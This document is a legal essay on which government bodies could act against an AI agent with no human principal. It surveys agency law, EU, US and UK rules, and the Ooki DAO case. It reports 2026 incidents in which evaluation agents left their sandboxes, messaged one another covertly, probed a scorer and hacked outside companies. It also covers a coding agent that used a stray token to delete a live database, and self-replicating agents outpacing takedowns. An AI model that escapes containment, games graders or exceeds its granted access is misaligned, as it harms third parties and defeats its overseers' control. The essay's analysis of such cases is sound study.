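# Which State Body Has Legal Authority over an AI Agent with No Human Principal

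## What an AI agent without a principal is, and how close real cases have come

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that takes actions towards a goal with little human involvement. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket, while a chatbot only answers questions about train times. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal study, compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Nearly every agent in use is run by a person or company that set the goal, pays for the computers and can switch the software off.

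Public authority depends on having a human being or a company that can answer, comply or refuse when a regulator demands records or a court grants an injunction. An agent that acts with nobody behind it raises the question of which state body may lawfully deal with it, and under what power. The question was purely hypothetical for a long time, but it became less so between July and September 2026, when four American companies disclosed that AI systems under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations, although nobody had told the systems to attack those organisations.

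### Agents, principals and legal persons

The legal meaning of "agent" is older and narrower than the computing one. The standard American definition is in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that Kolt takes as the leading authority. Under its § 1.01, agency arises when one person manifests assent that another person shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other person agrees. Control here means a right to direct the agent, whether or not the principal uses it well, so a client whose estate agent ignores an instruction is still the principal.

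Software cannot pass this test as it stands, because both parties must be persons. An AI agent is therefore not legally an agent and is closer to a tool. Lawyers still use the terms because they help identify the relevant human. For example, the law firm FKKS expects American courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed a system authorised what it did. In this looser sense, a principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that has the right to direct it.

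An agent without a principal is an AI system that pursues goals through its own actions, and that no person directs and no person can stop. A system that has deviated from its task still has a principal if its developer can shut it down.

An AI agent without a principal may still have an owner. Ownership is a property right, and a thing is ownerless only if no identifiable person has property rights in it. For example, a widow might inherit a trading program whose password only her late husband knew. She would own the program but be unable to direct it, and she might have trouble stopping it if it ran on rented machines abroad.

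A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) separates natural persons, whom the law recognises, from fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates. It classes everything else as an object, and reports that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on their status. It also cites a New York judge who in 2015 described the division between persons and things as "all-or-nothing".

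The reasons are partly historical, since the division goes back to Rome, and partly practical. FKKS points out that an AI system cannot pay a fine or appear in court. Courts also have an obvious motive for refusing to let a company avoid liability by blaming its software. A Canadian airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, but the tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

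People harmed by an AI can still have a remedy when the law treats it as an object, because the law normally traces what an object does back to a person. The manufacturer is responsible for a defective car, and the owner for a dog that bites. If harm cannot be traced to a person, lawyers call it an act of God. Alexander and colleagues observe that this approach works best for objects that are predictable and under somebody's control, and an agent without a principal is neither. Some scholars would give certain AI systems their own legal status, but current law does not.

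### Four situations

Talk of "rogue AI" runs together four situations that leave a state body with quite different people to turn to.

An escaped agent is one that has evaded the controls of a known developer. The developer still owns the computers on which the agent started and holds whatever rights the law gives in the underlying model. While the agent runs on those computers, the developer can stop it by ending the process. If the agent copies itself and its model to machines elsewhere, the state can still question and fine the developer, but the power to stop the copy lies with whoever runs those machines.

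An orphaned agent has outlived the person or body that deployed it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents on blockchains, describes three ways this can happen. The owner dies, loses the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or is a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that runs a common fund through blockchain software) whose members have drifted away. In these cases the agent usually still has an owner, but no one can command it. A dead person's property passes to heirs, a person who loses the keys still owns the agent, and many legal systems give ownerless goods to the state. One of the paper's imagined heirs has a will and a court order but "no address to serve them to".

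If the orphaned agent rents an ordinary server, the hosting company can shut it down, and probably will once the bills go unpaid. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent earns enough to cover its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner's death and then causes harm. Hu and Fangting add that an agent on a blockchain is only suspended when its wallet is empty, because anyone can restart it by sending it money.

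An anonymous agent has a living principal who directs it and can stop it, but whom nobody else can identify. Victims and investigators cannot tell it from an agent without a principal, and officials have to decide what they may do before they know which it is. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect some developers to release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, which would make the builders hard to trace. Leibo and colleagues point to agents that rest on open-source code from contributors around the world. Such agents have an owner, but the state cannot identify the owner, and the hosting company may be the only party it can reach.

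A sealed agent is built so that nobody, including its makers, can command it. Makers usually do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. If the agent generates its keys inside that area, only the agent holds them. Hu and Fangting explain that the deployer then cannot extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. The maker may remain the legal owner or may have given up ownership, but in either case cannot control the agent.

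Hu and Fangting go further and say that none of the model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders involved can stop a sealed agent. That seems too strong for an agent on a few machines. A sealed processor protects the agent's secrets, but whoever operates the machine can still turn it off. Their claim is more plausible for code that a public blockchain replicates across thousands of computers. In 2016, halting a single faulty contract of this kind, The DAO, required a contested change to the rules of the entire network.

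How much the plug helps depends on how many machines there are, and Qu and colleagues offer a scale for this. At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the money and the accounts, and shutting down the process ends the agent. At level 2 the agent pays its way: its expected revenue over a given period at least equals its operating cost, which is the sum of model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Money alone does not make it safe from shutdown, because it still depends on one host. At level 3 it can set up copies of itself on new machines, and the line of copies survives as long as

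λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

that is, as long as new copies come online faster than others can remove them. Level 4 adds the ability to rewrite its own strategies and code when platforms take countermeasures. The inequality has a legal side that Qu and colleagues leave alone. A state body that has to approach one host at a time is in a race, and the wording of its powers helps to set the takedown rate.

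### What a public body needs before it may act

A public body generally needs a legal basis for each coercive step it takes. That basis has four elements. The remit is the set of purposes for which a statute or order lets the body act. A power is a specific thing the body may do within its remit, such as search, seize, inspect or order. The trigger is the fact that must exist before officials may use the power. The addressee is the person the resulting order binds.

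When a food inspector finds rats in a restaurant kitchen, the remit is food safety, the power is closing the kitchen, the trigger is a risk to health, and the addressee is whoever runs the restaurant. The inspector can't act on unpaid taxes, which are outside the remit, or on a dislike of the menu, which isn't a health risk and so isn't a trigger.

An agent without a principal fits some of these elements better than others. Many remits name a subject such as safety, which a machine can endanger just as a person can. Triggers are harder to meet, because many require a suspected offence, and most serious offences need a mental element, meaning some person's intention, knowledge or recklessness. The addressee is the clearest problem, because an order to stop works by placing somebody under a duty, and an object cannot owe a duty. Such an agent lacks what Leibo and colleagues call addressability.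 People have bodies, names and identity papers, and companies have registered offices, but an agent has no fixed point of contact unless someone creates one.

Some powers, however, do not depend on the target's obedience. Officers with a search warrant can open the door themselves. A power to seize or disconnect requires an official who is allowed to act and a thing within reach. If an order must be addressed to someone, that may be a third party that has done nothing wrong, such as a hosting company. The absence of a principal therefore makes some powers unusable but barely affects others, depending on the wording of each statute.

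The body also needs jurisdiction, a recognised connection between the state and the case. The connection can be a person who lives or does business in the country, a thing located there, or events on its territory. Courts have long exercised jurisdiction over things. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the casks were the named defendant. Lawyers call this an action *in rem*, against a thing, and often use it when the owner is unknown.

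Scholars disagree about how to interpret such actions. Leibo and colleagues read the arrest of ships as the law personifying the vessel, and take it as a model for AI. Alexander and colleagues reply that nobody ascribes responsibility to ships or wine, and that the action lets a court dispose of property and bind everyone with an interest in it, whether or not they are present. The second account fits the practice better, since the court ultimately decides who gets the property. It also exposes a difficulty in applying the method to software, because the court must have the property within its reach and an agent, unlike a ship, may run as many copies in several countries at once.

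### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the entire intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model the agent used, so investigators would have been dealing with an anonymous agent.

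Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure how well the models could exploit software weaknesses, the company had run them with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to have no open internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives the fuller account. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never answered correctly. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave one another messages, regained internet access and searched other companies' systems for help. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed.

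OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator and, in its active periods, issued around a tenth of all assignments. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers, which had been OpenAI's first explanation. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get round.

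These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days on site and focused on 7 to 13 July. They had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted in its report, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

These agents had a principal. An agent's principal is whoever holds the right to direct it, and OpenAI, which had set the task and launched the runs, kept that right throughout. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and the record supports that description of the actions. Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside their task, and some withdrew. One hesitated and went ahead only after another agent had posted the word "GO", which it took for authorisation. For a few days there was something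 like a chain of command with no human in it. In the language of agency law, these agents exceeded their authority.

OpenAI could also have stopped them, but its staff did not understand what they were seeing. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message channel and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI started shutting the runs down only on 19 July, about a week after the main attack, in response to a further alert. The shutdown worked, and OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

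The case is therefore a mild example of escaped agents. Their actions reached other companies' machines, but the agents themselves ran inside evaluations that OpenAI controlled.

The disclosures that followed describe even milder cases. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest was in April. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using.

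Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It found no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own or tried to copy itself out. The newest of the three models stopped after recognising that the systems were real, but the oldest carried on, which makes the episode harder to explain as an honest mistake. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

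Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration". On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google had until then been among the few AI laboratories with no such lapse on record, as Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, quotes a Google executive as saying that the model accessed websites it "thought were part of the test".

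*谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统* (吴, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that Irregular had also run this test and that the test's fictional target shared a name with a real business. Google learned of the intrusions in late July and disclosed them only after journalists asked. According to Google, the model stopped when it detected that it was in a real company's system.

In all of these cases, the developer is known and could stop the agent. Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question. The delay before anyone knew is the important fact for defining a principal. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the developer discovered what its software had done only weeks or months afterwards, so it could not have told a public body any sooner.

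### Agents that hold their own keys and money

The evidence for sealed and orphaned agents comes from a different part of the industry, where people deliberately build software that maintains itself. The best-documented example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024 on a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments. Its agents run on language models, hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to raise money, and produce successors. Hu and Fangting cite a study of the system that recorded agents surviving and dying out under market pressure, exploiting platform quirks, and having descendants that behaved differently from one another. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is an earlier and simpler case.

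Spore.fun's design comes closest to the sealed agent, but in practice it falls well short. Qu and colleagues class both projects as partial forms of what they call a self-sovereign agent. They find that most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty coins, and that a policy change on one platform could put an end to them. Other recorded earnings are small. One agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week.

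In April 2026 Qu and colleagues named unreliability over long tasks as one of the main barriers to more independent agents, citing a benchmark of freelance work on which a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. That part of their case was weakened three months later, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept a joint project going for days. But OpenAI was paying for the computing power, so the incident provides little evidence about whether an agent could earn enough to support itself.

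No documented agent has yet been wholly without a principal. Qu and colleagues acknowledge the "current absence of fully self-sovereign agents", and Hu and Fangting, who take the prospect very seriously, write that it would take "exactly one immortal, deployer-less agent" to make the category real. The systems that showed great skill in 2026 ran on their developers' computers, and those built for independence have so far shown little skill, but nothing in the technology prevents a system from having both.

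The lack of documented cases is less reassuring for orphaned agents than for the other kinds, because orphaned agents are harder to notice. An escape leaves victims, and the makers of sealed agents tend to advertise them. But when an owner dies or loses the keys, the blockchain doesn't record the change. The agent keeps trading and its wallet keeps paying, so an official watching from outside would see the same kinds of transactions as before.

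## The view that a responsible person can always be found, so regulators suffice

Many officials and lawyers doubt that an agent without a principal will ever exist. People trained the model, gave it tools and passwords, and rent out the computers it runs on, and usually someone hopes to profit. On this view, an investigator who finds nobody in charge has stopped looking too soon, and a company that blames its agent is making an excuse. They conclude that regulators can use their existing power over people and companies and need no new power over machines.

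An accident in April 2026 shows why the view is attractive. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, hit a problem with its login details while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were lost too, all within about nine seconds. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. People had left a token with the power to delete live data where the agent could find it, on a platform that required no second confirmation. A regulator can ask about those decisions without working out why the agent acted as it did.

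*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that supports this view. The human user has goal autonomy, deciding what the agent is for, while the agent has only solution autonomy, choosing how to achieve that purpose. A regulator could therefore treat an agent much like a firm's staff, for whom the firm has always been responsible. Reed and colleagues warn that agents are less predictable than employees, but the firm can still be held responsible, and the unpredictability is a reason to supervise it more closely.

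### Ferguson and the FTC

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, holds this view in its plainest form. According to Brinsa, Ferguson promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. He wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

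The agency's investigation of AI companies became public five days later, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) names OpenAI, Anthropic and METR as the subjects and explains how the accord could matter legally. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived consumers, so the FTC can enforce a commitment that no statute required. But Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI.

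Ferguson's remark about audit trails does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents went well beyond their task. His legal position still holds, because the FTC does not have to show that anyone told an agent to do harm. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair, whatever the intent behind it, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits elsewhere do not outweigh it. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue Wyndham, a hotel group, under this test after criminals had repeatedly stolen guests' payment details. The FTC's complaint was about the weak security that had let the criminals in, and Wyndham settled. A developer that runs a dangerous agent in a poorly secured test environment is in much the same position.

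The FTC Act empowers the FTC to prevent only "persons, partnerships, or corporations" from using unfair or deceptive practices, with exceptions for banks and some other industries. The Act's definition of a corporation includes unincorporated associations, but only those that carry on business for their own profit or their members'. An AI agent is none of these, and the FTC describes the Act as a prohibition on conduct by businesses. The FTC cannot bring a case against an agent, and does not need to while a company is behind it.

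Finding the company does not prove that it broke the law, either. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that, under a policy statement the FTC has proposed, a company does not necessarily violate section 5 when its AI system gives wrong answers, but it does if it misrepresents how likely they are. The statement concerns deception, however, and a victim of hacking would have a better case under the unfairness test.

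Ferguson's own record narrows the position further. In September 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. By Brinsa's account, he thought the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer intended an illegal use. The agency withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. Combined with the remark about tools, this view makes the person who instructs a general-purpose tool responsible, but usually not its maker. That leaves a gap when that person is dead or untraceable, because the maker may be easy to find but, on Ferguson's test, may have done nothing wrong.

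A chairman's conference remarks are also not binding, even on the next chairman. Ferguson has shown little interest in a wider role for the FTC. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

### California's statute and Executive Order 14409

California has written part of this view into law. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*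 (2025).

Baker Botts, another law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the plaintiff in a negligence case must still prove duty, breach and causation. A developer can therefore no longer argue that the agent caused the harm by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and much the same evidence will often support both arguments. The statute also applies only "in an action against a defendant", so it doesn't help a victim who cannot find one, and it gives no public body the power to stop an agent.

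President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, six weeks before Hugging Face announced its intrusion. Much of the order concerns hardening government networks and working with companies on security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. In section 4, printed in the Federal Register, the president tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section also covers people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully.

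The order adds no new crime. It relies on existing offences, which Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* lists as identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* notes that the order also does not require anyone to get a licence before building or releasing a model. The word "utilizes" matters most here because it requires somebody to be using the AI, and nobody uses an agent that has no principal.

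Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises companies on such agents, reads the California statute, the executive order and the ordinary law of agency as all placing responsibility on the people and companies behind the software. It also cites the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, under which a contract can be valid even though an "electronic agent" made it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress thus foresaw automated dealing and handled it by attributing the agent's action to a person. But this works only if there is such a person, and the Act leaves it to courts to decide who that is.

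Even when the developer is known, the law may not hold anyone liable. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has pointed out that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable" under current law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his remark and the administration's opposing view that existing liability law works better than new rules. Weil's point rests on fault. The main hacking offence requires intention and negligence requires carelessness, so a developer that meant no harm and took reasonable care may be liable for neither.

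Members of Congress have responded with several bills. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would require developers to take reasonable steps to restrict their models' ability to hack and make them liable if they did not, so liability would still depend on fault. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, which would close the gap that Weil describes. A third bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, would let the Attorney General, the states and private parties sue developers under product liability law. None of the three would help if there were no developer left to sue.

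### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 identifies the responsible parties before anything goes wrong. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. Reed and colleagues find the term "deployer" unhelpful because it covers the final business user and leaves no separate name for the firms in between that adapt a model for a particular trade. Providers of regulated systems and models from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it, so that officials have someone to contact.

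The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run the electricity supply. The provider must manage the risks, build in logging, and design the system so that a person can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. If every provider and deployer obeyed these rules, few high-risk systems could become agents without a principal. But a general-purpose agent is not automatically high-risk. The duties were also due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them.

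Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which most agents run. Providers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce any "systemic risk", protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model for itself, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong against OpenAI or Google, but they all operate through the provider, and taking a model off the market does not stop a copy already running on somebody else's server.

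National market surveillance authorities, which also handle unsafe toys and appliances, have a power that depends less on cooperation. If an AI system presents a risk, the authority first tells the operator to correct or withdraw it. If the operator does not act in time, the authority must take provisional measures itself and can ban the system from the national market. It could use this power against a product whose maker has vanished. But the power was designed for goods on sale, and an agent that copies itself from one rented server to another is not on sale. The Act's list of operators includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not companies that merely rent out servers. As a last resort under the general EU rules on product safety, authorities can have access to an "online interface" blocked, but that term covers only websites and software that a business runs, or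 somebody runs for it, to offer its products.

The reporting duty has a similar weakness, because its deadlines start only when the provider learns of the incident. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner after a death or a major disruption of infrastructure. Under the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, the limit is five days for a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Google learned of the intrusions some two months after they happened, so even a strict deadline would have produced a late report. And if an agent is still running after its provider has ceased to exist, nobody has a duty to report.

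Whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents depends on its exemption for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing done to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer can therefore argue that its tests were laboratory work that leaked. The counterargument is that agents inside another company's live systems are in the real world, whatever the developer intended. The developer's reading fits the definition better, but it is weaker for a model that the company already sells, because the duties on systemic risk then apply and one of the Act's recitals refers to measures throughout a model's entire life cycle. The EU's courts have not yet settled the point.

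### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has no general AI statute. Since a white paper in 2023, successive governments have left AI to existing regulators, each within its own sector. This works best in finance. Under section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, no "person" may carry on a regulated activity, such as dealing in shares for clients, without authorisation or an exemption. If an authorised broker's trading agent starts manipulating prices, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order the broker to stop, fine it, and question the senior manager personally accountable for that part of the business.

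Reed and colleagues doubt that this chain will hold as agents become more independent. Regulators expect the responsible people to know the risks and be able to control them. But that knowledge is split between the developer, who knows how the model tends to fail, and the broker, who knows how it will be used. The FCA's own Mills Review, which they quote, warns that it may be difficult to identify "a de facto responsible party". Reed and colleagues still think regulators can hold firms to account, but they doubt that foresight can remain the basis for doing so. They would extend regulation to developers and other suppliers.

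These reforms would improve the supervision of authorised firms but do little about an agent that traded only on its own account, because the prohibition in section 19 applies to persons and the FCA would have no firm to instruct. An agent that breaks into computers may not belong to any sector. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, would find it easiest to investigate the company that the agent had hacked, since that company had a legal duty to keep its customers' data secure.

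### Ooki DAO

A regulator once pursued an organisation whose founders had tried to leave nobody in charge. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, a company whose blockchain software let people make leveraged bets on the price of cryptocurrencies. In August 2021 they handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose members voted with digital tokens. Kistner had told the community that after the transfer the founders could do little if regulators approached them.

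In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, settled with the company and the founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO on the same day. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC served the lawsuit through the website's help chat and a post in the members' online forum. Judge William Orrick also ordered the CFTC to serve the founders, who still held tokens. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading, and ordered its website closed.

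The case is good evidence that a group can be held liable even if it never formally organized. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of "person" includes associations, and under California law an unincorporated association is two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Token holders who voted on how to run the business met that description. Outside groups from the cryptocurrency industry argued the opposite to the judge, but the DAO itself never fought the case, so the ruling has less weight than a contested judgment would. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she saw no basis in the statute for holding members liable merely for voting.

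The method worked because there were human token holders. An agent that held all its own tokens would not be an association, which requires at least two persons. The same may be true of a DAO whose members have all left, although the founders could still be liable for what they did earlier. Agents that sell tokens to raise money, such as those on Spore.fun, would be an intermediate case. A regulator could try the Ooki argument on buyers who can vote on what the agent does, but buyers of a novelty coin with no vote look more like collectors. The remedy was also limited, because closing a website does not remove code from a public blockchain.

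### Paying for harm and stopping the agent

After an agent causes harm, regulators and courts can make somebody pay and can make the agent stop. The claim that a responsible person always exists is much stronger for payment than for stopping the agent, because a person can be liable for an agent long after losing control of it.

The view fits best when an escaped agent has a known developer, as in all the incidents of 2026. The FTC can investigate the developer, the Commission can demand its documents if the research exemption does not apply, and victims can sue. While the agent runs on the developer's machines, ordering the developer to shut it down also works. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". This makes sense because a developer that expects to pay for an escape has a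 reason to keep a way of ending one. Once an agent has copied itself elsewhere, however, the developer can still compensate victims but can do little to stop the agent.

Victims of an orphaned agent can still seek compensation for a while. In England and most American states, a victim can sue a dead person's estate for that person's carelessness while alive, though heirs may have spent the money before the agent does any damage. A British court can restore a dissolved company to the register, usually within six years, so that it can be sued. Neither procedure recovers the password needed to control the agent. If the agent depends on a commercial model, a telephone call from a regulator could well be enough to get the provider to cut off its access. That won't work if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, because no provider controls access to it.

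An anonymous agent is a hard case for this view because, although a living person directs it and is responsible, officials can't use that fact until they know who the person is. To find out, the FTC can demand records from "any person" that may hold them, including hosting and payment companies that have done nothing wrong. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make the search easier. Under their bill, the federal standards agency would write identification standards, voluntary for most organisations, so that companies could "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forkast describes a discussion draft, the AI AGENT Act, that would put the FTC in charge of agents for consumers and set up a registration scheme, though people who want to stay hidden are the least likely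 to register.

With a sealed agent, officials may know whom to blame. The FTC could argue that releasing software nobody can stop is an unfair practice, and in the EU a high-risk system without a stop function would break the design rules. The maker could owe a great deal of money but could not obey an order to shut the agent down. American courts do not usually hold people in contempt for failing to obey an order they cannot carry out, although many are less lenient when those people made compliance impossible themselves.

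The FTC's quickest route to court is Section 13(b) of its Act, which lets it seek an injunction against a "person, partnership, or corporation" that is breaking the law or about to. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the section does not allow the agency to recover money for victims, and Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill in April 2026 to restore that power (*FTC oversight hearing*, 2026). The FTC has used injunctions to cut off machines as well as to restrain people. In 2009 it sued Pricewert, a company that hosted networks of hijacked computers, and a court in California ordered the firms that supplied Pricewert's internet connections to disconnect it.

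The order against Pricewert's suppliers is the best precedent for the claim that regulators suffice, since it took effect without Pricewert's cooperation. But Pricewert was a company, and the order depended on the case against it. Under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their staff, and others who act in concert with them after receiving notice. A hosting company that rents a server to an agent without a principal is not acting in concert with anyone the FTC can sue. The company may well disconnect the agent if officials ask. If it refuses, or if the agent has already moved to another host, the FTC still needs a defendant before it can ask a court for an order.

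## The view that police can act against the machines without a culprit

Police can get a warrant to search a garage for evidence of a burglary before they have identified the burglar. They need grounds to think that somebody committed an offence and that evidence of it is in the garage. If the same holds for computers, the police have an advantage over the FTC, because a search warrant authorises officers to act and doesn't require a defendant.

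In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's office, although nobody suspected the newspaper of anything. Demonstrators had injured police officers who could not identify most of their attackers, so the police were looking for photographs. The Court ruled that police can search a place if evidence is likely to be there, even if its owner is not a suspect. Congress later gave the press special protection but left the general rule alone. Supporters of the view can also point to the FBI, which has been disabling botnets (networks of hijacked computers) since 2011 by sending commands to other people's machines.

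These powers require a crime, though not a named suspect, and when an agent has no principal, there may be nobody behind it who meant to commit one.

### The FBI's remit

The FBI's general authority comes from section 533 of title 28 of the United States Code, which lets the Attorney General appoint officials to investigate and prosecute "crimes against the United States". The Justice Department's *Delegation of the Attorney General's Authority to Investigate Credit Card Fraud* (1983) concluded that this covers every federal crime except those Congress has assigned exclusively to another agency. The Attorney General has delegated the task to the FBI. Congress has not assigned hacking exclusively to any agency, since the Secret Service may investigate it too.

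A later paragraph of *28 U.S.C. § 533*, as reproduced by FindLaw, is broader. It covers "other investigations regarding official matters" under the control of the Justice and State Departments, if the Attorney General directs them, and does not mention crime. An Attorney General could probably use it to have the FBI study an agent that nobody had yet linked to an offence. Investigators could interview engineers, read public blockchain records and accept any logs that companies volunteered. But the paragraph gives them no power to search or seize anything. They would need a warrant for that, and the warrant would have to relate to a crime.

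### "Knowingly" and "intentionally"

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Its list of offences opens with the word "Whoever", and nearly all of them depend on what that person knew or intended. For example, someone commits an offence if he or she "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information from it.

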